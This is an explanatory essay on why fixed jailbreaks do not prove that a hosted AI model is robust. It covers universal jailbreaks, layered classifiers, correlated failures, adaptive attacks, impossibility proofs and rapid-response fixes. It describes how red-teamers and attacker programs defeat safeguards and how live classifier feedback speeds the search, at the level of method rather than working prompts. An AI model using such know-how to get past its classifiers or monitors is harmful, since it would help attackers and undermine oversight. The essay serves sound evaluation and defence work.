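# Why fixed jailbreaks do not show that an AI model is robust, and how to judge when its safeguards are sufficient

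## Jailbreaks, safeguards and red teaming

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run their most capable AI models on their own servers and let people use them over the internet. These models can explain advanced biology and find flaws in software, which helps vaccine researchers and bank security teams but would also help someone planning an epidemic or a robbery. The companies therefore add safeguards, which are all the measures meant to prevent users from getting harmful help. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets the model to give that help despite the safeguards.

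When testers report a jailbreak, the developer usually blocks it with a fix, or mitigation, which is often called a patch if it is narrow. Testers often expect to find more jailbreaks even after theirs have just been blocked. A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) calls jailbreaks endemic to AI models. Someone still has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough, and a list of fixed jailbreaks is a poor guide to that.

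### One answer or a reusable method

Suppose a bookshop has a chatbot that must never give away the ending of a novel. After trying for a while, a customer gets it to name the murderer in one detective story. This is a jailbreak, but it does the shop little harm. Another customer finds a way of asking that works for every book in the shop if the title is changed. This is a universal jailbreak, which works across many prohibited requests without being redesigned for each. It is much more useful to someone who wants to publish a website of endings than to someone who wants to spoil one book for a friend.

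In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing models with most of the leading developers, Davies compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe that keeps producing accurate harmful information over the many exchanges a seriously harmful project needs. Many jailbreaks are much less powerful. When Anthropic proposed a way to rate the severity of jailbreaks in 2026, it noted that some unlock only minor misbehaviour and that the field has no agreed scale.

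OpenAI's threat model for cyberattacks focuses on universal jailbreaks. A threat model describes who might misuse a model, for what, and with what skill and resources. Meaningful help with an attack takes dozens to hundreds of turns. OpenAI argues that if every turn needs its own jailbreak, the model's work gets worse and the attacker needs exponentially more resources.

The chance of completing a harmful project falls exponentially with the number of turns only if blocks have consequences, such as a lost account. Suppose each turn has a 90% chance of getting past the safeguards, and the project needs fifty turns. If a single block ends the project, the chance of finishing is 0.9^50, or about half a percent. If the attacker can try again after a block, the project takes about 56 attempts instead of 50, too small an increase to deter anyone. OpenAI reasons similarly about biology. It worries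 less about one answer getting past one layer of safeguards, on the hypothesis that an attacker would need tailored troubleshooting repeatedly and that frequent refusals and bans would hinder this.

OpenAI still expects some universal jailbreaks to exist for any model, and tries to make them hard to find. That difficulty is measured by attacker effort, which is the expert hours, computing or money it takes to find a working jailbreak.

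### The path of one request

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 as a family of three models: the flagship, Sol, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. That September, it put GPT-5.6's safeguards on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an extended version of these safeguards for Astra, a stronger model.

A user with an ordinary account might ask GPT-5.6 Sol for help with a respiratory virus experiment that keeps failing. The user could be an honest virologist or someone who means to release the virus. Help that could serve either person is called dual-use, and OpenAI restricts the riskier parts of it.

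The first safeguard against the request is refusal training, the part of Sol's training that teaches it to decline prohibited requests. In OpenAI's tests of severe biological requests, Sol by itself responded safely 94.3% of the time. OpenAI later assembled prompts that attacker programs had written to get past GPT models, and Sol refused only 10.3% of the severe biological ones. OpenAI notes that these prompts deliberately targeted earlier models and do not resemble normal traffic. Still, refusal training alone is not enough against attackers who try to get past it.

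If Sol starts to answer, activation classifiers monitor its activations, the numbers the model computes internally on the way to each word. A classifier is a separate model that labels inputs, outputs or internal activity as harmful or harmless. If the activations suggest that harmful text is coming, the system pauses the answer on the user's screen and runs another check, which either blocks the answer or lets it resume. OpenAI uses this pausing system for higher-risk cases. It trains the activation classifiers separately for Sol and Terra because activation patterns differ between models.

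A fast topic classifier also scans every conversation, checking only whether the text concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity, not whether it is harmful. Our virus question concerns biology, so the conversation goes on to the safety reasoner, a slower model that works out where the response falls in a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the classifier and reasoner together caught 94.8% of the harmful biology cases and 80.6% of the harmful cybersecurity ones.

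The stranger may rephrase and try again, so OpenAI also uses account enforcement. When an account's behaviour crosses a risk threshold, automated systems, and sometimes staff, review it in more depth. OpenAI can then add monitoring, restrict what the account can do, or ban it. Astra can also use a stricter refusal boundary for accounts that look risky.

Institutions that employ legitimate virologists can apply for vetted access, which OpenAI calls Trusted Access for Biology Research. A parallel programme serves security professionals. Vetted users get some dual-use help that the system denies to everyone else, but they are still monitored and still can't get help in the most dangerous categories.

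Nearly all of these safeguards work only because OpenAI runs the model itself. Models that anyone can download must be judged differently because users can modify them outside the developer's control, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2025*. Users can remove the refusals on their own machines, where the developer can't monitor them, ban them or apply later fixes.

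### Why the layers are worth less than they look

Stacking safeguards like this is called defence in depth. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the case for it with a calculation: if each layer *i* misses an attack with probability *m_i*, and the layers fail independently, the attack gets through all of them with probability *m_1* × *m_2* × … × *m_n*. Three independent layers that each miss one attack in ten would together let through one in a thousand. But if all three miss the same tenth of attacks, they let through one in ten, the same as a single layer.

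Real stacks fall somewhere between. A standard measure of how far two layers fail together is the correlation φ, which is 0 when their failures are independent and, for two layers with equal miss rates, 1 when they always fail on the same attacks. The chance that both miss is

*m_1 m_2* + φ √[*m_1*(1 − *m_1*) *m_2*(1 − *m_2*)].

If two safeguard layers each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, 1% of attacks get past both. That share rises to 3.7% if the correlation between their misses (φ) is 0.30, and to almost 8% if it is 0.75.

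Those two values of φ come from an earlier experiment, described in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026), that tested seven defensive layers around one downloadable model. In all fifteen pairs that the researchers could measure, the layers tended to fail together, with φ between 0.30 and 0.75, and more attacks got through the whole stack than multiplication predicts. Once the researchers grouped the attacks by difficulty, almost all of the correlation between different types of layer disappeared, probably because some attacks are hard for every layer to stop. This is little reassurance, because a determined attacker will look for those attacks. The experiment covered one model, one attacking program and single-message attacks, so its numbers should not be applied to GPT-5.6.

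OpenAI trains Sol's biology refusals separately from its classifiers so that their failures will be less correlated. The system card gives scores for the layers but no φ, so it is hard to tell how well this works.

Safety engineers often picture layered safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese. As *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) explains, an accident normally happens only when the holes in every slice line up. This picture was developed for accidents, whereas attackers search for the holes deliberately. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which sophisticated attacks, built to break each layer in turn, defeated several layers at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that developers have made real progress on layered systems, but that attackers still succeed at a high rate.

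### Who attacks the model, and what they can see

Red teaming is testing in which people or programs try to defeat the safeguards as an attacker would. The developer's own staff carry out internal red teaming, while outsiders such as a government institute, a contractor or independent researchers carry out external red teaming. Four private organisations and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested GPT-5.6 for more than a month, with the institute testing over several rounds.

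Either group can use automated red teaming, in which programs search for jailbreaks at a scale no human team could match. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU-hours for this before the GPT-5.6 launch, equivalent to running one Nvidia A100 chip for about eighty years. Programs are also useful for regression tests, which rerun earlier attacks to check that old fixes still work.

What testers find depends heavily on how much they can see. With black-box access, they see only what an ordinary user sees, which is the model's answers and refusals. With white-box access, they can see everything, including the weights, the numbers that make up the model. Grey-box access is in between. OpenAI's outside testers could read the safety reasoner's reasoning and see the classifiers' verdicts in real time, and the UK institute also had the exact wording of the policies. A real attacker has none of this and has to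 guess which layer blocked the attempt. A grey-box tester is therefore likely to need fewer hours than an equally skilled outsider, though the ratio between the two may not be fixed.

### Attack success rate and over-refusal

The most common measure in red-teaming results is the attack success rate, the share of attempts or tasks in which an attack obtains prohibited help. The rate means little unless the reader knows what was attacked, how many times, and what counted as success.

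OpenAI tested the best universal jailbreak from its automated search on CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks. With blocking switched off, Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's capability. With the safeguards on, the same attack succeeded 10.0% of the time. After further fixes the rate fell to 0%, though this result covers only this attack.

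The number of tries matters just as much. Bengio and colleagues report that prompt injection, a related attack that uses planted instructions to misdirect a model, works about half the time when the attacker gets ten tries. If the tries were independent, each would succeed only about 7% of the time. A developer could publish either figure for the same model. In one of its own tests, OpenAI passes a model only if it resists every attack within the attacker's budget.

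Definitions of success vary too. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a 2026 paper on classifier defences, requires one strategy from its red-teamers that works on all eight harmful questions in a set. An answer counts if it scores at least half as high as one from a model with no safeguards. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which compares models from several companies, calls a jailbreak universal if it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. Its testers found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol, although the UK institute had found some in every round of its own cybersecurity testing before launch.

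A model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero, but it would be useless. Evaluators therefore also measure over-refusal, which means refusing or blocking a legitimate request. Safeguards that lower attack success tend to raise over-refusal. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it ought to refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while the share of harmless requests it allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%. Over-refusal is a bigger problem in cybersecurity. Security teams often need to build a working demonstration of a flaw to know whether it is urgent, and Astra completed only 2.4% of such tasks under its standard safeguards, compared with 92% with vetted access. OpenAI also warns that some of GPT-6 Luna's better jailbreak scores may come from a broader tendency to refuse, which is a good reason to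 distrust any robustness score reported without an over-refusal score.

### High and Critical

How strong a model's safeguards must be depends on what the model could do without them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two capability levels, both tied to "severe harm", which means that thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or that economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. A model at the High level significantly increases the risk from an existing route to such harm. A model at the Critical level opens a new kind of route with no ready precedent.

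| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, with suitable equipment, makes a regulated or new biological threat with no human involvement |
| Cybersecurity | Removes a bottleneck to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems with no human involvement, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal |

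A third category covers AI that speeds up AI research. If a model is rated High in either of the two areas above, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before release. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development. OpenAI treats all three GPT-5.6 models as High in both areas. In September 2026, Astra became its first model rated Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it will revise the scheme.

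The two levels indicate how much is at stake if the safeguards fail, not how well the safeguards work. The risk of harm that remains with the safeguards in place is called the residual risk, and OpenAI's framework requires the safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" it before release. A developer can try to show this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is below a stated level. Safety cases come from fields such as aviation and nuclear engineering, and Bengio and colleagues report that experts still dispute whether they suit general-purpose AI.

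## Why testers expect more jailbreaks after the reported ones are fixed

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute attacked its safeguards in several rounds. The institute's testers reported the jailbreaks they found, OpenAI changed the system in response, and the testers attacked it again. OpenAI reports that the testers found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours. Some of these kept working throughout long tasks in which the model, largely on its own, looked for software flaws and wrote code to exploit them.

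The jailbreaks also appeared to leave the model's hacking skills intact on public benchmarks. Jailbreaks don't always do this, but it seems to be getting more common. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% of its benchmark performance on average when jailbroken, compared with 33.1% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A preliminary test on a longer, more independent task showed larger losses.

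By launch, OpenAI had "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the specific jailbreaks that the institute had reported. It made a slightly stronger statement about the four private organisations that also tested the model, saying it had fixed everything they found. The institute still "expects further red teaming to surface similar jailbreaks". It could draw on recent experience, since its testers had needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the previous model, GPT-5.5, as The Decoder reported.

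The forecast is only that more jailbreaks will be found. It doesn't cover how many remain, how long the next one will take to find, or whether anyone will do damage with it. The system card gives no argument for the forecast, but the reasoning isn't hard to reconstruct, and there is evidence for and against each part.

### What a developer learns from a fix

To check a fix, a developer reruns the reported attack and sees whether it still works. In the earlier bookshop example, a customer could get the chatbot to reveal any book's ending by changing the book's title. The shop adds a rule against changed titles and reruns the customer's old messages, which all fail. The rerun doesn't show whether the customer could still get an ending by describing the book's cover instead.

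A fix designed around one attack may also stop others, so rerunning that attack can understate what the fix achieved. The developer has to try different attacks to find out how many others it stops.

The reported jailbreaks are also only the ones that a few people found in the time they had. The private organisations had just over a month to test GPT-5.6. Testers also differ in what they find. For example, the *AI Security Leaderboard* results for GPT-5.6 Sol are much more favourable than the institute's.

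Testers presumably find the easiest jailbreaks first, though, so the remaining ones should be harder to find on average, and enough rounds might use up everything a competent team can find in a week. If this was happening with GPT-5.6, each round should have taken the testers longer than the last. OpenAI doesn't report how long each round took, so outsiders can't check. Still, the testers don't seem to have been running out of ideas if they found new jailbreaks "often within hours".

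Someone might object that the institute's testers had grey-box access, which no criminal would get. In earlier joint testing of its biology safeguards, OpenAI had even given the institute versions of the model without some of the guardrails, and it had switched off some safeguards and enforcement so that the testers could examine one component at a time. If it did the same for GPT-5.6, the testers also didn't have to worry about losing their accounts.

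Live feedback from the classifiers can make the search for a jailbreak much faster. A lock with ten dials has ten billion combinations, and a thief who can only pull on the shackle may have to try them all. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, a hundred tries are enough. Ordinary users of GPT-5.6 are somewhere in between, because a refusal gives them some feedback, but only vague feedback.

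The time the institute's testers spent is therefore a poor estimate of how long a criminal would need, but it is better evidence that the weaknesses exist. Feedback helped the testers search for the jailbreak, but someone who obtained the finished jailbreak would presumably not need that feedback. One skilled attacker can also find a jailbreak and sell it to many others who could never have found it themselves.

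The argument also assumes that one weakness allows many attacks. This is plausible because people can word the same request in endless ways, and a fix covers only some of them. A small change to the attack may get past a narrow fix, while a broad one blocks legitimate users. The bookshop could stop its customer for good by refusing every question about how a story ends, but it would then also refuse parents who want to check whether the dog dies.

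The best evidence against this assumption comes from OpenAI's later model, Astra. OpenAI reran the old jailbreaks against Astra and tried systematic variations on established attacks. It measured the results with ExploitBench, a benchmark on which models turn known software flaws into working exploits. Neither the old cyber jailbreaks nor the variations produced an exploit that counted. Astra had better refusal training than GPT-5.6, so the fixes may not fully explain this result. Still, it looks as though a developer can sometimes block a whole group of related attacks, or at least those its own testers can think of. This part of the argument depends more than any other on how good the particular fix is.

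### Attackers who see the defence first

An attacker can examine the patched system before choosing what to try next. A test that uses a set list of old attacks doesn't account for this. Image recognition researchers learned this over about a decade, as they kept publishing defences against deliberately altered pictures and their colleagues kept breaking those defences with variants of simple, known attacks.

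In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in language models. The group, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The designers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The group attacked each defence adaptively, changing the attack based on how the defence responded. Some attackers were programs that revised their attempts automatically, and others were people, including more than 500 in an online competition. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they hadn't merely fooled the scoring system.

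| Kind of defence | Number tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wording in the model's instructions | 3 | Above 95% for all three |
| Training on examples of attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| A separate filter that flags suspicious text | 4 | Above 90% for three, 71% for the fourth |
| A hidden check that attackers are not supposed to know about | 2 | 95% for one, when the attacker knew how it worked; the other failed in every case |

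Attacks from a standard fixed set succeeded 2% of the time against one of the defences that relied on training, while adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time. A reader who saw only the first result would have had no warning of the second.

On a selection of the tests, human competitors succeeded on every one, while one of the automated methods succeeded 69% of the time. The comparison favors the humans, because a success by anyone in the competition counted. But the competitors had only limited information about what they were attacking, which weakens the objection about the institute's privileged access. That objection is weaker still because the attacking program beat one of the hidden checks 76% of the time without knowing anything about it, compared with 95% once the researchers supplied full details.

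Many of the successful attacks in the experiment looked innocuous, and Nasr and colleagues concluded that the filters could not have flagged them without also flagging harmless text considerably more often.

These percentages are not a reliable guide to GPT-5.6. Only two of the twelve defences were mainly meant to stop jailbreaks, and most of the rest dealt with prompt injection. The researchers tested each defence on its own, whereas OpenAI combines several and can also ban accounts. They also set no tight limit on the attackers' computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be beaten at all. OpenAI's stated aim is to make universal jailbreaks expensive to find, which an experiment without a tight limit on computing power can't measure.

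A high score on a fixed set of attacks is limited evidence of how a model will handle new ones. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On the severe biological prompts that Sol had mostly failed to refuse, Astra scored 98.2%. These are large improvements, but the attacks were aimed at Astra's predecessors. OpenAI partly allowed for this by taking half of the prompts from an attacker program that it had kept out of Astra's training, and by running a separate test in which attackers could adapt over several turns. Astra also did better than earlier models in that separate test, and this result is more informative than either of the fixed scores.

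In May 2026, *Revisiting JBShield* described adaptive evaluation as a prerequisite for credible safety claims. It also listed newer defences that adaptive attackers had beaten, including several that monitor a model's activations, much as OpenAI's activation classifiers do. Those attackers used access to the model's internals that OpenAI's users don't have, so the results are a reason for caution about such classifiers but don't measure how well OpenAI's work.

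Nasr and colleagues conclude that no experiment can prove a defence robust. The most a tester can do is try as hard as possible to break it and fail. A failed attack is therefore stronger evidence of robustness when more skill and time went into it, and rerunning last month's jailbreaks provides rather little evidence.

### The record so far

The simplest reason the institute's testers expected to find more universal jailbreaks in the next round is that they had found them in every round before. Davies, whose team at the institute had by then been testing models for two years, reported that the team had jailbroken every model it tried.

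Each round tested a different version of the system, so one good enough fix could end a record like this at any time. But the forecast is about what happens after a round of fixes, which is what the earlier rounds tested. Finding several jailbreaks in an unchanged system would have shown only that it had several vulnerabilities.

Jailbreaks have also become much harder to find. Davies's team broke one model in about ten minutes with an attack that was already public. A second model, released six months later, took more than seven hours. Davies attributes the improvement mainly to deliberate investment in safeguards, since more capable models were only slightly more robust by themselves. Progress has been uneven. One model took about five hours to jailbreak for the kinds of biological misuse its developer had focused on, but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Between developers,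 the time varied from around half an hour to five hours. Davies calls time a rough measure, and it depends on who is attacking and what they can see.

So fixes make attacks slower and more expensive, which is a good reason to keep making them. This doesn't contradict the institute, because testers can expect to find another jailbreak and also expect it to take longer. Whether the extra time matters depends on the attacker. If three experts each worked seven hours at $200 an hour, their jailbreak would cost $4,200. That would deter a bored teenager but not a gang planning a bank robbery, though the gang would have more trouble finding the experts than paying them.

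Jailbreaks can also become easier to find as attackers improve their methods. Davies has seen the team's own methods become more sophisticated each time the defenders made progress, and expects this to continue wherever attackers are dedicated enough. OpenAI likewise reports that better attacking programs now let it test more effectively with the same amount of computing. Criminals who built similar programs would gain the same advantage.

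Astra offers the closest later test of the forecast, although it is a different model with stronger safeguards. The old jailbreaks stayed fixed, but OpenAI searched for new techniques and found more jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. OpenAI then fixed those too. In these searches, it had the advantage of access to Astra's reasoning and the internal policies. Four private organisations with grey-box access found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria, which required an attack to unlock forbidden behaviour while leaving the model able to do the task.

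That is a better result than for GPT-5.6, in which the private testers found problems for OpenAI to fix. But OpenAI's account of Astra's jailbreak testing doesn't include a round by the UK institute, which had the most striking record against the previous model. The account therefore doesn't show whether the institute could have jailbroken Astra too.

The evidence strongly supports the institute's forecast. With the same access and a few more weeks, skilled testers would very likely have found another universal cyber jailbreak in the launch version of GPT-5.6. The evidence is much weaker for some related claims. It doesn't establish that the next jailbreak would also take hours to find, or that an outsider would have found the same ones. It also doesn't establish that GPT-5.6's biology safeguards were as weak as its cyber safeguards, because all the jailbreaks the institute reported were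 in cybersecurity.

### Is there always another jailbreak?

Some researchers have tried to settle the matter by proof. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of two components, one that behaves badly and one that behaves well:

*P* = *αP*₋ + (1 − *α*)*P*₊

*P* is the probability that the model gives to each text, *P*₋ and *P*₊ are the probabilities that its bad and good components give, and *α* is the weight of the bad component before any input. Safety training makes *α* small, but the user's input changes the weights, because a model tends to continue a text in the same manner.

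Suppose the input consists of sentences typical of the bad component. Wolf and colleagues assume that the two components are distinguishable, which means roughly that each such sentence adds at least *β* on average to the logarithm of the odds in favour of the bad one. After *n* sentences, the odds have grown from about *α* to about *αe*^(*βn*). The bad component takes over once *n* is larger than log(1/*α*)/*β*. The exact theorem guarantees that an input of length

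(1/*β*) × (log(1/*α*) + log(1/*ε*) + log 4)

exists, where *ε* is how close the attacker wants to get to fully bad behaviour on a scale from −1 to 1.

In experiments on Meta's Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimated log(1/*α*) at between 18 and 30 and *β* at between 5 and 20, for behaviours unrelated to weapons or hacking. If log(1/*α*) is 20 and *β* is 10, the bad component starts with a weight of about one in 500 million. With *ε* at 0.1, the theorem still guarantees that some input of about 2.4 sentences will succeed. If training makes the bad component a million times rarer, the guaranteed length increases by only 1.4 sentences.

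Other precautions help in a similarly limited way. A fixed safety instruction at the start of every conversation lengthens the input guaranteed to produce bad behaviour in proportion to the instruction's own length. If the system generates several answers and picks the best-behaved one, the required input grows only with the logarithm of the number of answers. Wolf and colleagues also conjecture that safety training might make bad behaviour easier to reach in one respect, by making it more distinct from good behaviour and so raising *β*.

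The theorem assumes that the bad behaviour has some probability to begin with, so it would not apply if training had removed that behaviour entirely. It also assumes that the model's weights and internal workings stay fixed while it is in use, and that the model divides neatly into components, which is an open question for real models. The theorem concerns only what the model itself will produce, whereas GPT-5.6 also has classifiers that can block the answer and staff who can ban the account.

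In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that for some models, no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones. Their proof hides a harmful request in a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but takes a set amount of computing to solve. The model has enough computing time to solve the puzzle. A filter that must run much faster than the model doesn't, and it can't detect that the puzzle contains a request.

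This proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, as many cryptographers believe, and that the filter uses much less computing power than the model and has no access to its internals. The assumption about computing power is reasonable, because a filter as powerful as the model would be expensive and would itself need safeguards. The larger limitation is that Ball and colleagues construct a special model, and they acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived. They show that some model defeats every such filter, but not that GPT-5.6 does. They reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often foreshadowed real attacks. In 2016, for example, thieves stole over $60 million through contracts on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, by using a flaw that had seemed purely theoretical. That's a fair reason to take the proof seriously as a warning, but it doesn't make the proof apply to any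 particular product.

Ball and colleagues have a similar result for filters that check the model's answers. It holds even for filters with more computing power than the model, but it matters only where the harm in an answer is hard to recognise. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the firm exclude certain kinds of client. Working exploit code in plain view is much easier to recognise as harmful. OpenAI's activation classifiers fall outside the result about prompts because they read the model's internal activity.

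Neither proof shows how hard it is to find a jailbreak in a model that a company hosts. Even a short jailbreak can be hard to find, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10^94 possible strings of twenty words. Attackers don't search blindly, and Wolf and colleagues give a method for constructing their inputs. But the method requires text from the bad component, which they could only approximate by retraining a downloadable model. In Ball and colleagues' proof, the attacks take little effort, but the model is artificial. The institute's testers attacked the real system and noted roughly how long it took, so their record is much better evidence for the forecast than either theorem.

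### From a jailbreak to a robbery

Even a universal jailbreak does not cause harm by itself. OpenAI's threat model for GPT-5.6 covers three kinds of cyber catastrophe: an intrusion into industrial control systems, an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software, and a multibillion-dollar intrusion into international banking. The groups that might attempt these attacks are short of technical skill, staff, equipment and money, and must avoid detection. OpenAI judges that GPT-5.6's improvements in hacking are broad but shallow and don't necessarily remove these obstacles, especially when the target is well defended.

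This is a good reason not to equate "jailbroken" with "dangerous". However, OpenAI's reassurance is about attackers who need a new jailbreak for every turn, so it doesn't cover the jailbreaks the institute found, which lasted through long tasks and seemed to reduce the model's ability only slightly. An attacker who had one of those would not have to start again at every turn, but would still have to keep an account open and get past the target's defences.

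OpenAI also designs its safeguards against individuals and small groups with moderate skills and little money, who attack large numbers of poorly defended systems, hoping to break into some of them. A model with broad but shallow hacking skills may be enough for these attackers.

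## What different kinds of fix remove and what they leave

A developer that receives a report of a jailbreak can block the reported prompt, train a classifier on similar attacks, redesign its classifiers, or change what the model itself refuses. It can also ban accounts, reserve risky help for vetted users, or train a new model without the dangerous material. Developers tend to call all of these "mitigations" in their system cards, so a reader who learns that a jailbreak was "mitigated" still doesn't know which other jailbreaks the fix stopped.

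The bookshop has much the same options. It could block the customer's exact message, train the chatbot on similar ones, have someone check each reply, or ban the customer. It could discuss endings only with people who show that they teach literature. As a last resort, it could use a chatbot that wasn't trained on novels, which would reveal no endings but would also sell few books.

The speeds in this comparison are rough estimates, and a developer in a hurry may do better.

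| Fix | What it blocks | How far it generalises | Speed | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking one prompt | The reported attack and close copies | Hardly at all | Hours | Very little |
| Training a classifier on the attack and generated variants | Attacks of the same family | About as far as the variants do | Days | Some false alarms |
| Redesigning the classifiers | Attacks that relied on a gap in the old design | Widely, until someone finds another gap | Months | Can rise or fall |
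| Changing refusal training | Prohibited requests, including disguised ones if the training works | Widely, but the next model may lose it | A week or more | Refusals of similar harmless requests |
| Acting against accounts | Further attempts by a user whom monitoring has flagged | To any technique that monitoring detects | Minutes to days | Heavy for a user flagged by mistake |
| Restricting access | Risky help for everyone without vetting | Widely, unless a jailbreak gets past the restriction | Days to weeks | Heavy for legitimate users without vetting |
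| Removing training data | Help that depends on the missing knowledge | To every jailbreak, where the knowledge is really gone | Only with a new model | Everyone loses the knowledge, including defenders |

### The automated attack on GPT-5.6

Before GPT-5.6's launch, OpenAI's best automated jailbreak solved 10.0% of the CyberGym hacking tasks with the safeguards on. After further fixes, it solved none. The test was demanding in one respect, because the tasks took hundreds of steps of software tool use and OpenAI counted a task only if the attack got past the safeguards throughout.

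The result covers only one attack because OpenAI searched for jailbreaks, took the one that did best, changed the system, and ran that jailbreak again. Suppose the search had also found a second, quite different jailbreak that solved 9% of the tasks. The fixes might have stopped it too or left it at 9%, and OpenAI would have reported 0% either way.

In symbols, let *s*(*a*) be the share of tasks that attack *a* solves on the fixed system, and let *a*\* be the attack that did best before the fixes. OpenAI reports that *s*(*a*\*) = 0. But attackers will use whatever works best now, so what matters is the maximum of *s*(*a*) over all attacks. That maximum is at least *s*(*a*\*), so the test shows only that it is at least 0%, which is true of any system.

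The fixes are still useful. Finding that jailbreak took a very large search, and an attacker who had found it would now have to find another. OpenAI also used the attack to guide its wider work on robustness, so the changes may well have stopped some related attacks. To find out, OpenAI would have to repeat the search against the fixed system with a similar budget and report the new best attack. It did something closer to this with Astra, where fresh searches found jailbreaks that rerunning the old ones could not have revealed. As GPT-5.6's launch approached, the UK institute's testers were finding other universal jailbreaks.

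### Training on attacks that nobody has tried yet

A developer can broaden a fix by predicting what an attacker might try next and blocking those attempts too. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Rapid Response*. They reasoned that since no defence had stopped every jailbreak, developers should get better at reacting to new ones.

Their method begins with one example of a new jailbreak. A language model then writes many more that apply the same strategy to other prohibited requests, which the researchers call proliferation. The developer uses these variants to adapt its defences. In the bookshop, a second chatbot would take the customer's message about one detective story and write several hundred like it about other novels, and the shop would train its filter on all of them.

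Peng, Michael and colleagues compared five ways of using the variants. Retraining a classifier that checks users' inputs worked best. Given one example of each jailbreak strategy, this method cut the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 on new attacks of the same kinds, and by a factor of more than 15 on attacks that differed more from the examples. The results also depended on how many variants the language model wrote and how good it was at writing them.

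A 15-fold reduction is large, but it may not be enough against someone who can keep trying. Suppose an attack originally worked 48% of the time. Cutting that by a factor of 240 leaves 0.2%, and an attacker with fifty independent tries would have about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once. Cutting it by a factor of 15 leaves 3.2%, which raises that chance to about 80%. An attacker who suspects that the developer has retrained its filter has good reason to try attacks that differ from the old examples.

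These results are dated, since they concern models from 2024 and jailbreak strategies that researchers had already published. But the general approach has spread. OpenAI had a rapid response team for GPT-5.6 and announced a round-the-clock programme for Astra. Such a team can use any kind of fix, including very narrow ones, so having one is better evidence that a developer responds quickly than that its fixes are broad. Three of the five researchers behind *Rapid Response* went on to work on Anthropic's classifiers, the best-documented example of a developer redesigning a safeguard after people broke it.

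### Redesigning the classifiers

Anthropic published its Constitutional Classifiers in 2025. One classifier checked the user's prompt, and another checked the model's answer as it came out. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written set of rules about what is harmful and acceptable. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the system added 23% to the computing needed to run the model and refused 0.38% of real traffic, which made it hard to deploy widely.

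Further testing exposed a gap in the design: the second classifier checked answers without seeing the questions, and some answers are harmful only in context. Suppose a bookshop employee checks the chatbot's outgoing messages and sees "Yes, it was him". The employee can't tell whether the chatbot has identified a murderer or confirmed who wrote the introduction to *Middlemarch*. Training the employee on more outgoing messages won't help much, so the shop has to let the employee read the customer's question.

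Anthropic did the equivalent by replacing the pair with a single "exchange classifier", which checks each part of the answer together with the conversation that led to it. It then compared the two designs using its red-teaming test of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It counted a jailbreak as a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five of the eight.

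Participants found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the older design and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, or about half as many per query. With counts this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large roughly a quarter of the time if the two systems were equally strong. But the search times also favour the exchange classifier. Participants found four jailbreaks that got answers to all eight questions under the older design, taking 27 hours each on average. They found only one under the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours.

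Outsiders contributed to the redesign too. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* summarises how the UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, attacked several versions of the classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found universal jailbreaks and other weaknesses, and Anthropic responded by changing the architecture and making targeted improvements to the filters. It isn't clear whether the exchange classifier was one of those changes. The UK institute also found over a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's biology safeguards for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI made fixes in several places, including the product and the training of its classifiers.

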